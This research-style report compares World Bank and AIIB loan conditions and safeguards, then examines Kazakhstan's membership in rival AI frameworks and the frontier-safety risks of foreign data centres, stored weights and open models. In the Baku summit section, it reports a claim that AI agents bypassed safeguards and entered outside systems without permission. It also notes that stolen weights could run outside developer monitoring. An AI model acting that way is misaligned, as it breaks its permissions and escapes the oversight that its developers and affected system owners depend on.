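Some World Bank loans support a government's budget instead of a particular project. To get one, the government has to meet conditions, such as amending its bankruptcy law or publishing its spending. Chinese lenders rarely ask for such reforms, so a government that can borrow from them has an alternative when it negotiates with the World Bank.

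Hernandez (2015), in *Are “New” Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*, studied 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013, although the estimates of Chinese aid, compiled largely from media reports, covered only 2000 to 2012. The average World Bank loan to these countries had 36.5 conditions in 1988 and 7.6 in 2013. Hernandez compared each country with itself over time and allowed for changes that affected all of them. When Chinese aid to a country multiplied by about 2.7 (one log-point), the country's World Bank loans had 16% fewer conditions the following year. The abstract of the journal version (Hernandez 2017) gives the figure as 15% for every percentage-point increase in Chinese aid.

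Both percentages look much too large. Hernandez describes the numbers in the 2015 tables as marginal effects, meaning changes in the number of conditions. The number for China is about −0.15 at a time when most loans had 10 to 20 conditions, so the reduction is about 1%. The 16% comes from a conversion formula meant for a different kind of coefficient. Under the same formula, a 1% increase in French aid would mean 219% more conditions, which is not believable.

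The effect could still matter for a country that went from no Chinese aid to a large amount, because such a change covers many log-points and might remove two or three conditions. But the result is fragile. It lost statistical significance in one analysis with fewer control variables, and it appeared only in low-income countries, although Hernandez had expected richer borrowers to bargain harder.

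In *Negotiating over Transparency*, McLean studied which conditions borrowers resist, using data on 807 World Bank projects approved between 2004 and 2017. McLean measured a borrower's closeness to China by how many Chinese aid projects it had and how closely its UN General Assembly votes matched China's. Borrowers closer to China on either measure accepted fewer conditions, especially on public administration and the management of public money. A borrower whose votes were one standard deviation further from China's than average accepted about 1.1 more conditions on public administration, a large difference given that projects with any such conditions had 2.1 on average. Each additional Chinese project was associated with only about 1% fewer conditions in total.

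McLean argues that governments fight hardest against reforms that expose them to scrutiny, and that a credible Chinese alternative helps them win. That fits the pattern, but a government that is becoming less open might both vote with China more often and refuse transparency reforms, without using its alignment with China as leverage. Borrowers that voted with the United States also got lighter conditions, so close ties to either power seem to help. The research is split, as McLean cites a study by Clark and Dolan that found no effect of Chinese aid on how strict World Bank conditions were.

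Richard Clark, a political scientist, compared International Monetary Fund (IMF) members that belonged to regional emergency lenders, some of which cooperated with the IMF and some of which competed with it. In JOP Blog's *Can International Organizations Constrain States?*, Clark reports that members of competing lenders, such as the Russian-led Eurasian Fund for Stabilization and Development, negotiated less demanding IMF programmes. Members of cooperating lenders did not, because the lenders had agreed on common policies and borrowers could not use one lender's terms to bargain with the other. Clark's summary does not give the size of the effect.

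Indonesia shows how such bargaining might work. In February 2000 the IMF approved a $5 billion loan to the country with 27 mandatory reforms. That spring Indonesia helped found the Chiang Mai Initiative, a network of Asian currency swaps that looked like a possible alternative to the IMF. Indonesia's economic adviser, Rizal Ramli, demanded a renegotiation, and by September the IMF had cut the reforms to 17. The timing fits Clark's argument, but Indonesian leaders had complained about the IMF's terms since 1998, so it is hard to know how much the new network contributed.

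### Borrowers that drew back from the World Bank

AIIB membership itself seems to have reduced countries' business with the World Bank, at least for a while. *The Impact of China's AIIB on the World Bank* (Qian, Vreeland and Zhao 2023) follows 155 countries that borrowed from the World Bank between 1992 and 2019, including 31 founding members of the AIIB. The founders were already on a different trend from other borrowers before 2016, which makes a simple difference-in-differences comparison unreliable. The study therefore uses a statistical model to estimate how many World Bank infrastructure projects each founder would have had without the AIIB.

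From 2016 to 2019 the founders had 0.66 fewer new infrastructure projects a year than the model predicted, a drop of about 22%. The effect was strongest in 2017, weaker in 2018 and too small to distinguish from zero in 2019. When the researchers reran the analysis as if the AIIB had opened in 2014, they found no effect in the two years before it actually opened. Projects in other fields, such as health and education, did not fall, which is consistent with the AIIB lending only for infrastructure at that time. Founders also seem to have borrowed less money, but that estimate is much less precise.

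Borrowers moving projects to the AIIB does not fully explain the drop in World Bank projects. The drop also appeared among founders that had not yet borrowed from the AIIB, and it persisted when the researchers counted AIIB projects as World Bank projects. Qian and colleagues suspect that governments were tired of slow approvals and intrusive advice. They report that the World Bank takes more than two years on average from concept to first payment, while the AIIB takes seven months from concept to approval. These figures exaggerate the gap because they cover different stages. The researchers could not establish whether the borrowers or the World Bank caused the drop, though three interviews and the absence of tougher World Bank terms suggest it was the borrowers.

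Alexandra Zeitz, whose 2021 study Qian and colleagues cite, examined whether the World Bank would imitate China's focus on infrastructure or specialise in something else, such as governance. In data on more than 100 countries, Zeitz found that the World Bank imitated China, giving a larger share of infrastructure-heavy projects to countries that received more Chinese aid. This is compatible with the 22% drop, since Zeitz studied loans and grants from China's government across all borrowers, while Qian and colleagues studied the founders of a multilateral bank. Neither result concerns the terms of the loans, so the World Bank could still apply its usual rules to the additional infrastructure projects.

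The United States mildly punished some of the states that defied it by joining. *In-Group Punishment in International Relations* (Qian, Vreeland and Zhao, 2024) examined the votes of the American director on the World Bank's board. After the AIIB's founding, the director became more likely to oppose or abstain on new projects for founding members with close ties to the United States, but not for other borrowers. Such votes rarely stop a loan, because the United States cannot block ordinary lending alone.

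World Bank staff may have reacted in the opposite way. In a more recent conference paper, Qian, Vreeland and Zhao found that the World Bank rated projects in the founding states more highly after 2016, which they interpret as an attempt to accommodate those states. The higher ratings could also reflect better projects. But if staff rated projects generously to keep borrowers, the World Bank's standards weakened without any change to its written rules, and counting loan conditions would not reveal it.

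### What the new bank copied

Copying an established rulebook is a common way to win over sceptics. Clark and Pratt analysed about 10,000 economic treaties from 1944 to 2015 and found that drafters were most likely to copy liberal agreements when they needed legitimacy with Western audiences and would lose little freedom of action by doing so. They also ran an experiment in which officials of leading economic organisations saw a new institution as less threatening, and were more willing to cooperate with it, if it had copied existing rules. The AIIB was in a similar position because it wanted European members, a good credit rating and partners for its first loans.

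The AIIB adopted its environmental and social framework in February 2016, six months before the World Bank approved a replacement for its own.

| | World Bank | AIIB |
|---|---|---|
| Current framework | Approved in August 2016, applied from October 2018 | Adopted in February 2016, revised in 2021 |
| Standards | Ten, with separate ones on labour, biodiversity and cultural heritage | Three, on assessment, resettlement and Indigenous peoples; the first also covers labour and biodiversity |
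| Indigenous peoples | Must give consent in certain cases, such as relocation | Client must consult them and show broad support; consent only where national law requires it |
| Complaints | Inspection Panel, since 1993 | Project-affected People's Mechanism, since 2019 |

Both banks require an assessment before construction, compensation for people who lose land, and consultation with those affected. Their written rules differ mainly on Indigenous peoples. The AIIB requires consultation and broad support, closely following the World Bank's 2005 policy. The World Bank later switched to requiring consent, and the gap exists partly because the AIIB did not update its rule to match.

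Under an April 2016 agreement, the World Bank prepared and supervised the projects it financed jointly with the AIIB, following its own policies on procurement, the environment and social protection. Three of the AIIB's first four loans, approved that June, were for projects it shared with another development bank. One was a programme to improve Indonesian slums, to which the AIIB and the World Bank contributed $216.5 million each. The World Bank's protections applied to residents whom the programme displaced, even though the AIIB provided half the foreign money.

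American University's *If US Attempts World Bank Retreat, AIIB Could Step In* (2025) describes joint financing as especially common in the AIIB's early years. By February 2025 the AIIB had approved 306 projects worth $59 billion. In 2023 it agreed to guarantee up to $1 billion of the World Bank's loans to governments, which let the World Bank lend more. Clark's theory predicts that lenders led by rival powers will seldom cooperate like this. Their cooperation was an exception, and it may help explain why the World Bank's safeguards came under less pressure than Washington had feared.

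### How the AIIB applies its rules

The AIIB's own framework matters most when the bank lends without another development bank as a partner, and the best-known dispute concerns such a loan. In 2018 the AIIB agreed to lend $248 million for roads, water supply and other works at Mandalika, a tourist resort on the Indonesian island of Lombok. In March 2021 a group of UN human rights experts reported that the authorities had evicted Indigenous Sasak people without proper compensation and had intimidated those who objected. The bank replied that a review had found no evidence of coercion or force in the land acquisition. If the experts were right, the bank had an adequate resettlement rule but did not adequately supervise compliance with it.

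Campaigners also object to loans through intermediaries. In 2017 the AIIB committed $150 million to an Asian investment fund run by the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's arm for private business. Campaigners later traced some of the fund's money to a cement company in Myanmar with its own coal mine. People affected by such a company may not know that a development bank helped finance it, and so may not know where to complain. But the IFC managed the fund, so the case is as much a criticism of the World Bank as of the AIIB.

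Until 2021 the AIIB asked clients to publish environmental assessments in good time but set no minimum number of days. Its revised framework normally requires publication 60 days before approval for the riskiest government-backed projects. Under US law, the American director at the World Bank may not support a project with major environmental effects unless its assessment has been available for 120 days. The AIIB has no American director, so copying the World Bank's text would not put it under the same outside pressure.

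These cases do not show that the AIIB supervises its projects worse than the World Bank does. Journalists calculated in 2015 that World Bank projects had physically or economically displaced about 3.4 million people over a decade, and the World Bank admitted serious failings in its resettlement work. A fair comparison would match similar projects at the two banks and count violations. Neither the campaigners nor the studies of lending have done this.

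### Which of these changes count as erosion

Lighter conditions at the World Bank, the AIIB's imitation of the Bank and the Bank's loss of projects have different implications for safety rules, though writers on Chinese lending often treat them as signs of one trend.

The loan conditions that Hernandez and McLean counted are mostly reforms of budgets, courts and markets rather than safety rules, so lighter conditions at an older lender don't show that safety standards eroded. Some economists welcome fewer conditions, because heavy ones can be intrusive and governments often ignore them. The closest equivalent of a frontier safety standard is a safeguard, such as the duty to assess a dam before building it. None of these studies measured whether the World Bank relaxed its safeguards for borrowers that had Chinese alternatives.

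The World Bank rewrote its safeguards in 2016, and human rights groups complained that the new version relied too heavily on borrowers' own laws and agencies. Competition from the AIIB is an unlikely cause, since the review began in 2012, the year before Xi proposed the bank, though it may have affected the final stages. The new safeguards were broader in some respects, adding a full labour standard that the old policies lacked.

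The AIIB copied most of the World Bank's stricter requirements, so on paper the higher standards spread instead of eroding. If the AIIB fails to enforce them, as critics allege it has at Mandalika, people near its projects have less protection than its written rules require, but the World Bank's rules have not changed.

A shift of business erodes safeguards only if projects go ahead under weaker rules than they would otherwise have had. Fewer World Bank projects could also mean that a government built less or paid for the work itself. Qian and colleagues showed that the AIIB did not simply take over the missing projects, but they did not trace whether China's state banks or private lenders financed them instead. If a Chinese state bank with looser safeguards paid for a dam that the World Bank would have supervised, the people downstream lost protection, even though neither multilateral bank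 weakened its rules.

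## What have Kazakhstan and other states between the two AI camps done so far?

Kazakhstan has obtained technology from both camps and has repeatedly proposed AI rules at international meetings, but by early December 2026 no other government or organisation was known to have adopted any of its proposals. Its own AI law predates its membership of either framework. Other states with ties to both sides, such as Indonesia, Brazil and Vietnam, are not known to have changed a domestic AI safety rule because of a membership either.

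### What Kazakhstan gets and gives

Most of the hardware is American. Both of Kazakhstan's national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200 chips, and the first started late because the government had to wait for an American export licence, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, an October 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. In June the AI ministry and the telephone company Kazakhtelecom signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American data-centre developer, for a site at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining and power-generating city. The plan is for 100,000 Nvidia chips and a $10 billion investment. Construction has begun, and the AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, wants 186 megawatts running in 2027.

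If that happens, Kazakhstan's rules will matter more to frontier safety than they do now. By a rough calculation, a single cluster of 100,000 chips of the planned types could reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations in a few days. A company could train a frontier model at Ekibastuz, or rent the chips to run someone else's.

Kazakhstan's national language models draw on both American and Chinese technology. Developers built the two flagship Kazakh-language models, KazLLM and Sherkala, on open weights from Meta. A third national model, AlemLLM, came from a partnership with the Chinese company 01.AI, according to Allen Alekeyev's *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (2026), an opinion article in The Astana Times. 01.AI's chief executive, Kai-Fu Lee, sits on the president's AI council, according to *The second meeting of the Council for the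 Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the national wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna. Washington might have had grounds to object if 01.AI's engineers had used the American chips, but it is not known to have objected.

In return, Kazakhstan mainly offers raw materials. The Times of Central Asia reports that the country mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactor operators that year, second only to Canada. A plant to produce 15 tonnes a year of gallium, a metal used in some chips, is still only planned. The uranium gives Kazakhstan less bargaining power within Pax Silica than one might expect from its share of the supply, because the sales began long before the coalition existed. Washington could expel Kazakhstan and still receive the uranium unless Kazakhstan retaliated.

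Kazakhstan has made different offers to China. In Shanghai on 17 July, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev proposed a "Digital Bridge" for trade between the two countries. He also promoted Alatau City, a planned digital city with its own legal regime, to investors "first of all, from China", according to his office, Akorda (*The Head of State addressed the World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, 2026).

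Economics largely explains both sets of deals. Oil makes up about half of Kazakhstan's exports, and the government wants AI to become an export industry. Kazakhstan has also long cultivated ties with Russia, China and the West at the same time. Madiyev gave another motive for joining WAICO, saying that countries now compete for "the opportunity to help shape international AI rules" (quoted in The Astana Times, *Why Kazakhstan's WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions*, 2026).

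### The AI law

Kazakhstan adopted its Law on Artificial Intelligence in November 2025, before Pax Silica or WAICO existed, so membership in either cannot have shaped the text. The law took effect on 18 January 2026. In October 2025, Tokayev had already welcomed China's plan for an AI organisation, in remarks that Akorda published, but there was no agreement to follow yet.

The law bases its requirements on the risk a system poses, and makes the owners of AI systems responsible for labelling synthetic content. It has no known rule specific to frontier models. Viewers and the government cannot learn from a label on a video whether the model that made it could help someone break into a power station. Alekeyev points out that American companies own most of the widely used models, so the government has to negotiate labelling with the same firms that signed the Joint Commitment.

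Tokayev does not seem to want a much stricter law. He told a technology forum in Astana on 1 October that rules must not become so heavy that teams and capital leave for other jurisdictions, according to The Astana Times' *Tokayev Calls for Responsible AI Development, Stronger Technology Cooperation* (2026). He would reserve stricter requirements for uses that affect security, citizens' rights and vital interests. Governments trying to attract investment often take this position, and Kazakhstan would probably take it even if it had joined only one of the regimes or neither.

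### What came of the proposals abroad

| Date | Kazakhstan's proposal or event | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2025 | Central Asian declaration on responsible use of AI | No declaration known |
| 17 July 2026 | Offer to host WAICO's first meeting and a regional office | No published answer; WAICO's treaty not known to be in force |
| 2 October 2026 | "Washington Model" as the basis for a UN treaty | For presentation at the G20 summit on 14–15 December |
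| 15 October 2026 | AI as a sixth field of work for an Asian security forum | No decision known |
| 6 November 2026 | Aqaba Process meeting on AI security in Astana | Meeting held; no joint declaration found |

Kazakhstan began proposing AI rules before it joined either camp. Aliyev (2025) reported the earliest of these proposals in *Kazakhstan calls for Central Asian countries to develop AI usage declaration*.

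In his Shanghai speech, Tokayev made his most specific proposal about safety, asking for common standards for testing and certifying AI systems and a permanent platform where experts would discuss regulation. In the same speech he offered to host WAICO's inaugural meeting.

Kazakhstan could help bring that meeting about. WAICO's agreement needs one more ratification to take effect. If Kazakhstan ratified next, it would sit on a founding Council with China and Russia. Those two could outvote it, but it could argue for its testing standard before any other signatory joined. There is no report that it has ratified. Its president signed a law this year ratifying the UN cybercrime convention, so the delay is unlikely to reflect a general difficulty with treaties. The government has not explained the delay, which might reflect the parliamentary calendar or caution about the State Department's draft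 letter.

Trump and six American companies signed the Joint Commitment on 29 September. On 2 October, Tokayev told his AI council that this "Washington Model" could become the basis for an international treaty under the UN, according to The Astana Times' *Tokayev Urges AI-Driven Industrial Transformation* (2026). He also told the council to draft a Kazakh initiative for the G20 summit in Miami.

Nobody has published such a draft, and writing one would be difficult. Companies made the accord's promises, so a treaty would have to turn them into duties for states, for example by requiring each government to make its frontier developers hire an outside auditor. Chinese developers took no part in the accord, so Beijing would have to accept an American text for its own industry. Washington might also object, given its scepticism of supranational bodies. Neither government is known to have endorsed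 the idea.

The G20 summit in Miami will take place on 14 and 15 December, and it is uncertain what Kazakhstan will say there. The group's innovation ministers met in North Carolina in September and agreed on texts about skills and voluntary partnerships. On 5 December, Madiyev (2026) used a Newsweek article, *Kazakhstan's deputy PM*, to ask the summit for workforce programmes, research collaboration and technology partnerships. The article mentions Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Statement but not WAICO or the Washington Model. It was a pitch to American business, so the omission does not prove that the government has dropped the proposal. But if the government meant to make it a priority, it would probably have said so nine days before the summit.

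Kazakhstan isn't a G20 member and will attend as a guest of the United States, as it attended the Russian summit in 2013 and the Chinese one in 2016. Trump announced the invitation on 23 December 2025 and said he would also invite Uzbekistan's president, according to The Times of Central Asia's news page *G20 Summit*. The invitation came before Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica and praised the accord, so it cannot have been a reward for either. The Astana Times' *Tokayev Prepares for G20 Summit in Miami Amid Deepening Kazakhstan-US Ties* (2026) describes preparations continuing on 18 November, four months after Kazakhstan signed in Shanghai. So far, joining WAICO has not visibly damaged Kazakhstan's standing in Washington.

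The Aqaba Process, which King Abdullah II of Jordan started in 2015 to coordinate action against terrorism, has no permanent membership and takes no binding decisions. Tokayev and the king co-chaired its Astana meeting, and the presidents of Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan attended. The subject was terrorists' use of AI for propaganda, recruitment, deepfakes and fundraising, which overlaps only slightly with frontier safety. News Central Asia found no communiqué and only one concrete proposal by a head of state, the Uzbek president's offer to host a regional office of the UN's counter-terrorism body.

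### Messenger between the camps or free endorsement

A state that both camps trust might carry safety ideas to governments that would ignore the same ideas from Washington or Beijing. The best evidence for this comes from a 15 October summit in Baku of the Conference on Interaction and Confidence Building Measures in Asia, which Kazakhstan founded in the 1990s and whose members include China and Russia. Tokayev said there that AI must not develop faster than people's ability to control it, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Puts Forward New Initiatives on Security, Energy and Digital Cooperation* (2026). In a fuller version carried by the broadcaster Astana TV, he said that AI agents had already bypassed safeguards and entered outside systems without permission, and argued that such cases could aggravate conflicts between states without international legal mechanisms. He raised AI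 and information security again on 11 November in Moscow, at a summit of the CSTO, the Russian-led military alliance, according to The Astana Times' *Tokayev Highlights AI-Driven Security Risks at CSTO Summit in Moscow* (2026).

These were warnings about loss of control, delivered to an audience that included Russia, and few other leaders are in a position to deliver them there. But Tokayev spoke only in general language. The accord he praised in Astana has specific terms, such as an external auditor for each company, but published accounts of his proposals in Baku and Moscow do not mention them, and he is not known to have asked WAICO's members to adopt them. There are also no reports of Kazakhstan pressing Washington to accept a testing standard from WAICO.

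The less flattering reading is that Kazakhstan is endorsing commitments that only others would have to keep. No Kazakh company is known to develop frontier models, so the Joint Commitment would impose nothing on Kazakh industry. The praise also pleases Trump. The Times of Central Asia's *Tokayev Seeks to Take Trump's AI 'Washington Model' Global* (2026) describes the praise as part of a pattern that includes Tokayev's statement in July that the administration's "common-sense policies" matched his own vision. At the same council meeting, he complained that extra approvals and "repeated testing" hold up promising AI projects. He was talking about factory pilots, not frontier models, but the complaint doesn't suggest that his government is eager to add checks.

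Alekeyev offers a more favorable version of the same account. In this view, Kazakhstan supports Washington's norms and gives Beijing an institutional presence, and doing both helps it become a place where others negotiate the rules. This describes Tokayev's conduct well and would also explain why he proposes many venues but few obligations.

The second reading fits the record better so far, mainly because Kazakhstan has not taken an obvious step that would support the first. It could require any developer that sells a model to its government, or runs one at Ekibastuz, to have an independent auditor of the kind the Joint Commitment describes. That would risk losing a supplier such as 01.AI, which might not have one. No such requirement has been reported. If Kazakhstan adopted one, the case for seeing it as a messenger would become much stronger.

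Endorsements that commit a government to little can still matter later, if negotiators need wording that several governments have already accepted. But the trade agreements give some reason for doubt. Jordan's agreement with the United States was strict only where American industry wanted it to be. The Washington Model would need a similarly determined sponsor, and Kazakhstan is too small to be one.

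### States with one membership and ties to the other side

The Astana Times was probably mistaken when it listed Qatar among WAICO's 29 founding signatories in July. Qatar later signed Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration, so it would be a second dual member if the listing were correct. But Qatar does not appear on SESEC's list of WAICO members, and RUSI still described Kazakhstan as the only dual member in late October.

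Indonesia and Brazil are more typical. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Indonesia as a founder, and Brazil signed the agreement the same day, a month after attending the G7 summit as a partner. Vietnam signed two weeks later. Intel has a large chip assembly plant there, and Nvidia agreed in 2024 to open a research centre. All three governments have reasons to keep on good terms with Washington, but none has joined Pax Silica.

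Their main AI rules were also under way before they joined WAICO. Brazil's Senate passed a broad AI bill in December 2024, a year and a half before the signing in Shanghai. Vietnam's AI law took effect in March 2026. Indonesia issued a non-binding circular on AI ethics in 2023 and was drafting further rules in 2025. No government is known to have written, dropped or loosened a rule on testing or incident reporting because it signed WAICO's agreement. That is weak evidence that the agreement had no effect, since most legislatures need more than four or five months to act. A regulator might also have changed its guidance in Portuguese, Indonesian or Vietnamese without attracting attention abroad.

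Malaysia hosts many data centres that use American chips and trades heavily with China. In July 2025 it began to require permits for exporting or transshipping advanced AI chips of American origin, after Washington had pressed it to stop them reaching China. The rule predates WAICO's founding by a year and concerns smuggling, not the behaviour of models. It suggests that a government between the two camps will tighten a rule when a supplier of something it needs asks it to. Nobody is known to have made a similar request about frontier safety.

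Kazakhstan's conduct so far supports hardly any general conclusion about dual membership. It has belonged to both groups for less than five months, and both require little of it on safety, so it has had no strict promise to keep or break. Most of what is known about its proposals comes from the president's office or from newspapers repeating the office's statements, which would not record a private refusal or a condition attached to a chip licence. Its conduct should become more informative in 2027 if the data centre at Ekibastuz opens on schedule, because the government will then have to decide which developers may use the American chips there and what tests to require of them.

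## Can a state in both camps weaken the rules on frontier models?

A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build the frontier models. Kazakhstan, the only dual member, has no frontier developer to regulate, so its testing rules would not change how these models are made. It can still affect what happens to finished models. It can host the computers, protect the weights well or badly, choose which models its ministries install, accept or reject other governments' tests, and vote in international bodies. It is not known to have weakened a frontier safety rule in any of these ways, so most of the evidence comes from states and companies that deal with several regimes but do not belong to both frameworks.

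### Data centres under lighter rules

Training a model abroad frees a developer from fewer rules than one might expect. The EU's AI Act covers any general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company trained it, and the American state laws also regulate developers rather than data centers. The host's law matters more for models that have not been released yet, or that a customer modifies on rented chips. Washington's voluntary reviews would also miss much of that work. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials told companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, not early versions.

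American companies don't seem to go abroad for lighter safety rules. Researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, visited the United Arab Emirates in late 2024. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* reports that nearly all the leading American cloud and AI companies would consider sites there at least as attractive as American ones if chip licences kept coming quickly. The attractions included plentiful energy and fast construction.

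An executive of G42, the UAE's leading AI company, told researchers that its strict security controls were driving customers to competitors with looser ones. G42 had an interest in saying so because it wanted relief from American conditions, but this is still the most direct sign that buyers of computing power shop around for lighter rules. The executive proposed that Washington impose the same requirements on companies everywhere, much as carmakers that had met California's emission limits had reason to want them elsewhere.

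Hosted data centres have mostly run finished models so far. At the time of the visit, G42 and its subsidiary were building three for Microsoft, with a combined capacity of 160 megawatts, and Microsoft intended to run finished models there too. The campus that G42 and American companies are now building in Abu Dhabi should reach 5 gigawatts, about thirty times as much. Companies could choose to train frontier models in a country with that much capacity, and its own rules would then matter more.

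### Chips and weights held abroad

A chip needs a model's weights in memory to run it. In an account of its investments in the UAE, Microsoft says it uses chips there to offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so copies of some very capable models have presumably been in the country for some time. A thief who obtained a copy could run the model without the developer's monitoring, whatever rules the developer had accepted at home. The host state influences the risk of theft through its police, its inspectors and its choice of who may work in the data center.

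CSIS saw no evidence against the companies' claim that security at the G42 site matched normal American commercial standards, but it doubted that such standards would stop a hostile state's hackers in either country. A data centre in the Gulf may therefore be no less secure than one in Virginia, although keeping more copies of a model in more places gives thieves more chances to steal it. Outsiders can also misuse the chips by renting their computing power over the internet.

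War is a further risk. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* reports that Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE on 1 March 2026 and that debris damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes disrupted banking and other services, but there are no reports of a stolen model. Soliman (2026) argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* that the strikes did not end the region's ambitions. Deliveries of advanced chips to the UAE had begun by May 2026.

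The United States has no general rule on model weights stored abroad. The Biden administration wrote one covering exports of chips and weights, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before the rule was due to apply, that it would drop it, according to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*. The government can still act against a single model, as it did with Anthropic's Mythos in June 2026.

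### Models that anyone can download

Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and China promotes open models to developing countries alongside WAICO. In the week of the signing in Shanghai, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights and was the largest open model up to then. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) described it as matching the top models of OpenAI and Anthropic. The best open models are now some months behind the best closed ones, but they are still powerful.

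A ministry in Astana could install Kimi K3 without asking anyone's permission, and might well do so without an official test of its dangers. Nolan's sources say the American review scheme appears to exclude open models. China's checks mainly concern banned speech, and Kazakhstan's law is not known to require a test either. The EU is stricter, because its extra duties for models with systemic risk also apply to open models.

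Defenders of open models argue that many independent users will find flaws that a single company would miss. That is an advantage, but once users find a flaw, nobody can withdraw the copies already in use.

Dual membership adds little to this route. Any state can download a model, and Moonshot would not change its testing because Kazakhstan refused one. A government has more control over what its own offices and national data centres run, and importers acting together would have even more. If the 38 WAICO signatories agreed to buy only services built on independently tested models, Chinese developers would have a reason to commission the tests. China is instead offering developing countries 5,000 research projects over five years, plus training and cooperation centres, with no reported testing condition.

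American pressure can also push states towards open models. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), an opinion column, cites a Politico report that executives were "unnerved" by an order that forced Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its latest models. The order was apparently the June action on Mythos, and the government later reversed it. A customer that has lost access once has a good reason to keep a downloaded model as a backup, and no foreign government can attach safety conditions to a copy it cannot switch off.

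### Accepting the other camp's tests

A small state could save money by accepting tests that a larger one has done. Suppose Kazakhstan admitted any model that had passed either an American or a Chinese test. Developers would choose the easier test, which would become the country's real standard. If Kazakhstan required both, a model would have to meet the stricter requirement on every point, but it would also have to pass China's test for banned speech, so Kazakhstan would import censorship along with safety. A government that wanted only the safety requirements would have to write its own list, which takes expertise that few small states have.

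No government is known to have accepted the other camp's frontier tests in this way. Because the United States keeps its framework secret, a foreign regulator could accept an American result only on trust.

Developers of open models worry that buyers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. An American review could therefore influence purchases in Astana even if the United States and Kazakhstan had no agreement. Buyers would not know, however, which dangers the reviewers had looked for.

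### Votes and drafting

Kazakhstan would have one of 38 votes in WAICO's Council if every signatory ratified, and Pax Silica has no voting body. The cybercrime talks showed that members of a stricter regime can improve a rival text, but dozens of those members took part, and they held most of the data that the other side wanted. Kazakhstan has neither advantage in WAICO.

Zweifel-Keegan argues that the winners of technological revolutions are those whose standards others adopt, and that countries spread Chinese standards when they adapt Kimi K3 and build tools around it. If so, a state's choice of model may matter more than its vote. But these are mostly software standards, and a country can use Chinese software interfaces while requiring strict safety tests.

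### What chip licences achieved in the UAE

Advanced chips are the best example of a supplier getting a host to tighten its conduct. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs G42, which once had close ties to China. A senior G42 representative told CSIS that the company sold its stakes in ByteDance and two other Chinese technology firms in November 2023. It also scrapped Chinese equipment, including Huawei's, that it valued at $1.7 billion to $2 billion, although much of it had already depreciated. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides." Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and later that year the United States reportedly approved chips for a site that Microsoft operated.

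CSIS doubted that G42 had fully broken with China. Bloomberg had reported that G42's Chinese holdings went to Lunate, an investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon also oversees. The state telecoms company e&, which owned 40% of the firm building Microsoft's data centres, signed a new agreement with Huawei in February 2024. China also did not publicly object to the break, so CSIS wondered whether the Chinese and Emirati governments had an understanding.

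The UAE signed the Pax Silica declaration on 14 January 2026. The following month G42 announced a plan to track where its American chips are, who uses them and for what. Jacob Helberg of the State Department called this a voluntary pilot, according to *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026). The UAE ambassador to Washington says of American technology, "We are not hedging," on the embassy's page *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

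On 10 July the Commerce Department relaxed its export rules for the UAE. Its notice, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets Emirati government agencies and eight American companies, with their subsidiaries, receive advanced chips there without a licence. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have the same right only until 6 April 2027. After that they must apply to keep it, unless they have become American companies. The department cited the country's export controls and its help to the United States during the war with Iran.

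| Arrangement | Conditions against theft or diversion | Conditions on models and their use |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between Microsoft and G42, April 2024 | Cybersecurity, export controls, checks on customers | A commitment on "responsible AI"; a reported ban on surveillance |
| Approval of up to 35,000 chips for G42, November 2025 | Security and reporting requirements | None known |
| G42's tracking plan, February 2026 | Location of chips, access, authorised use | None on model safety |
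| Relaxed American rule, July 2026 | Compliance record of companies seeking approval | None |

The conditions almost entirely concern the diversion of technology. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes the department's description of the November terms as "rigorous security and reporting requirements". A person quoted in Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* said G42's measures were meant to keep chips from reaching China. The closest thing to a frontier safety measure is G42's promise of stricter checks on customers who train frontier models. These checks can establish who the customer is, but they don't require anyone to test the resulting model. Better security does help frontier safety in one way, by making model weights harder to steal.

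Washington can also relax the conditions, and has already done so for foreign policy reasons. It is unclear what the United States got in return, according to the summary of *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026). New purchases made without a licence are presumably not bound by the terms a licence would have carried, and the tracking system remains voluntary. The deadline is now Washington's main leverage over G42. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

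G42 also applies its strictest controls only to a separate environment for American chips, so strict rules will probably stay confined to such environments, just as Japan's extra protections for European personal data apply only to that data.

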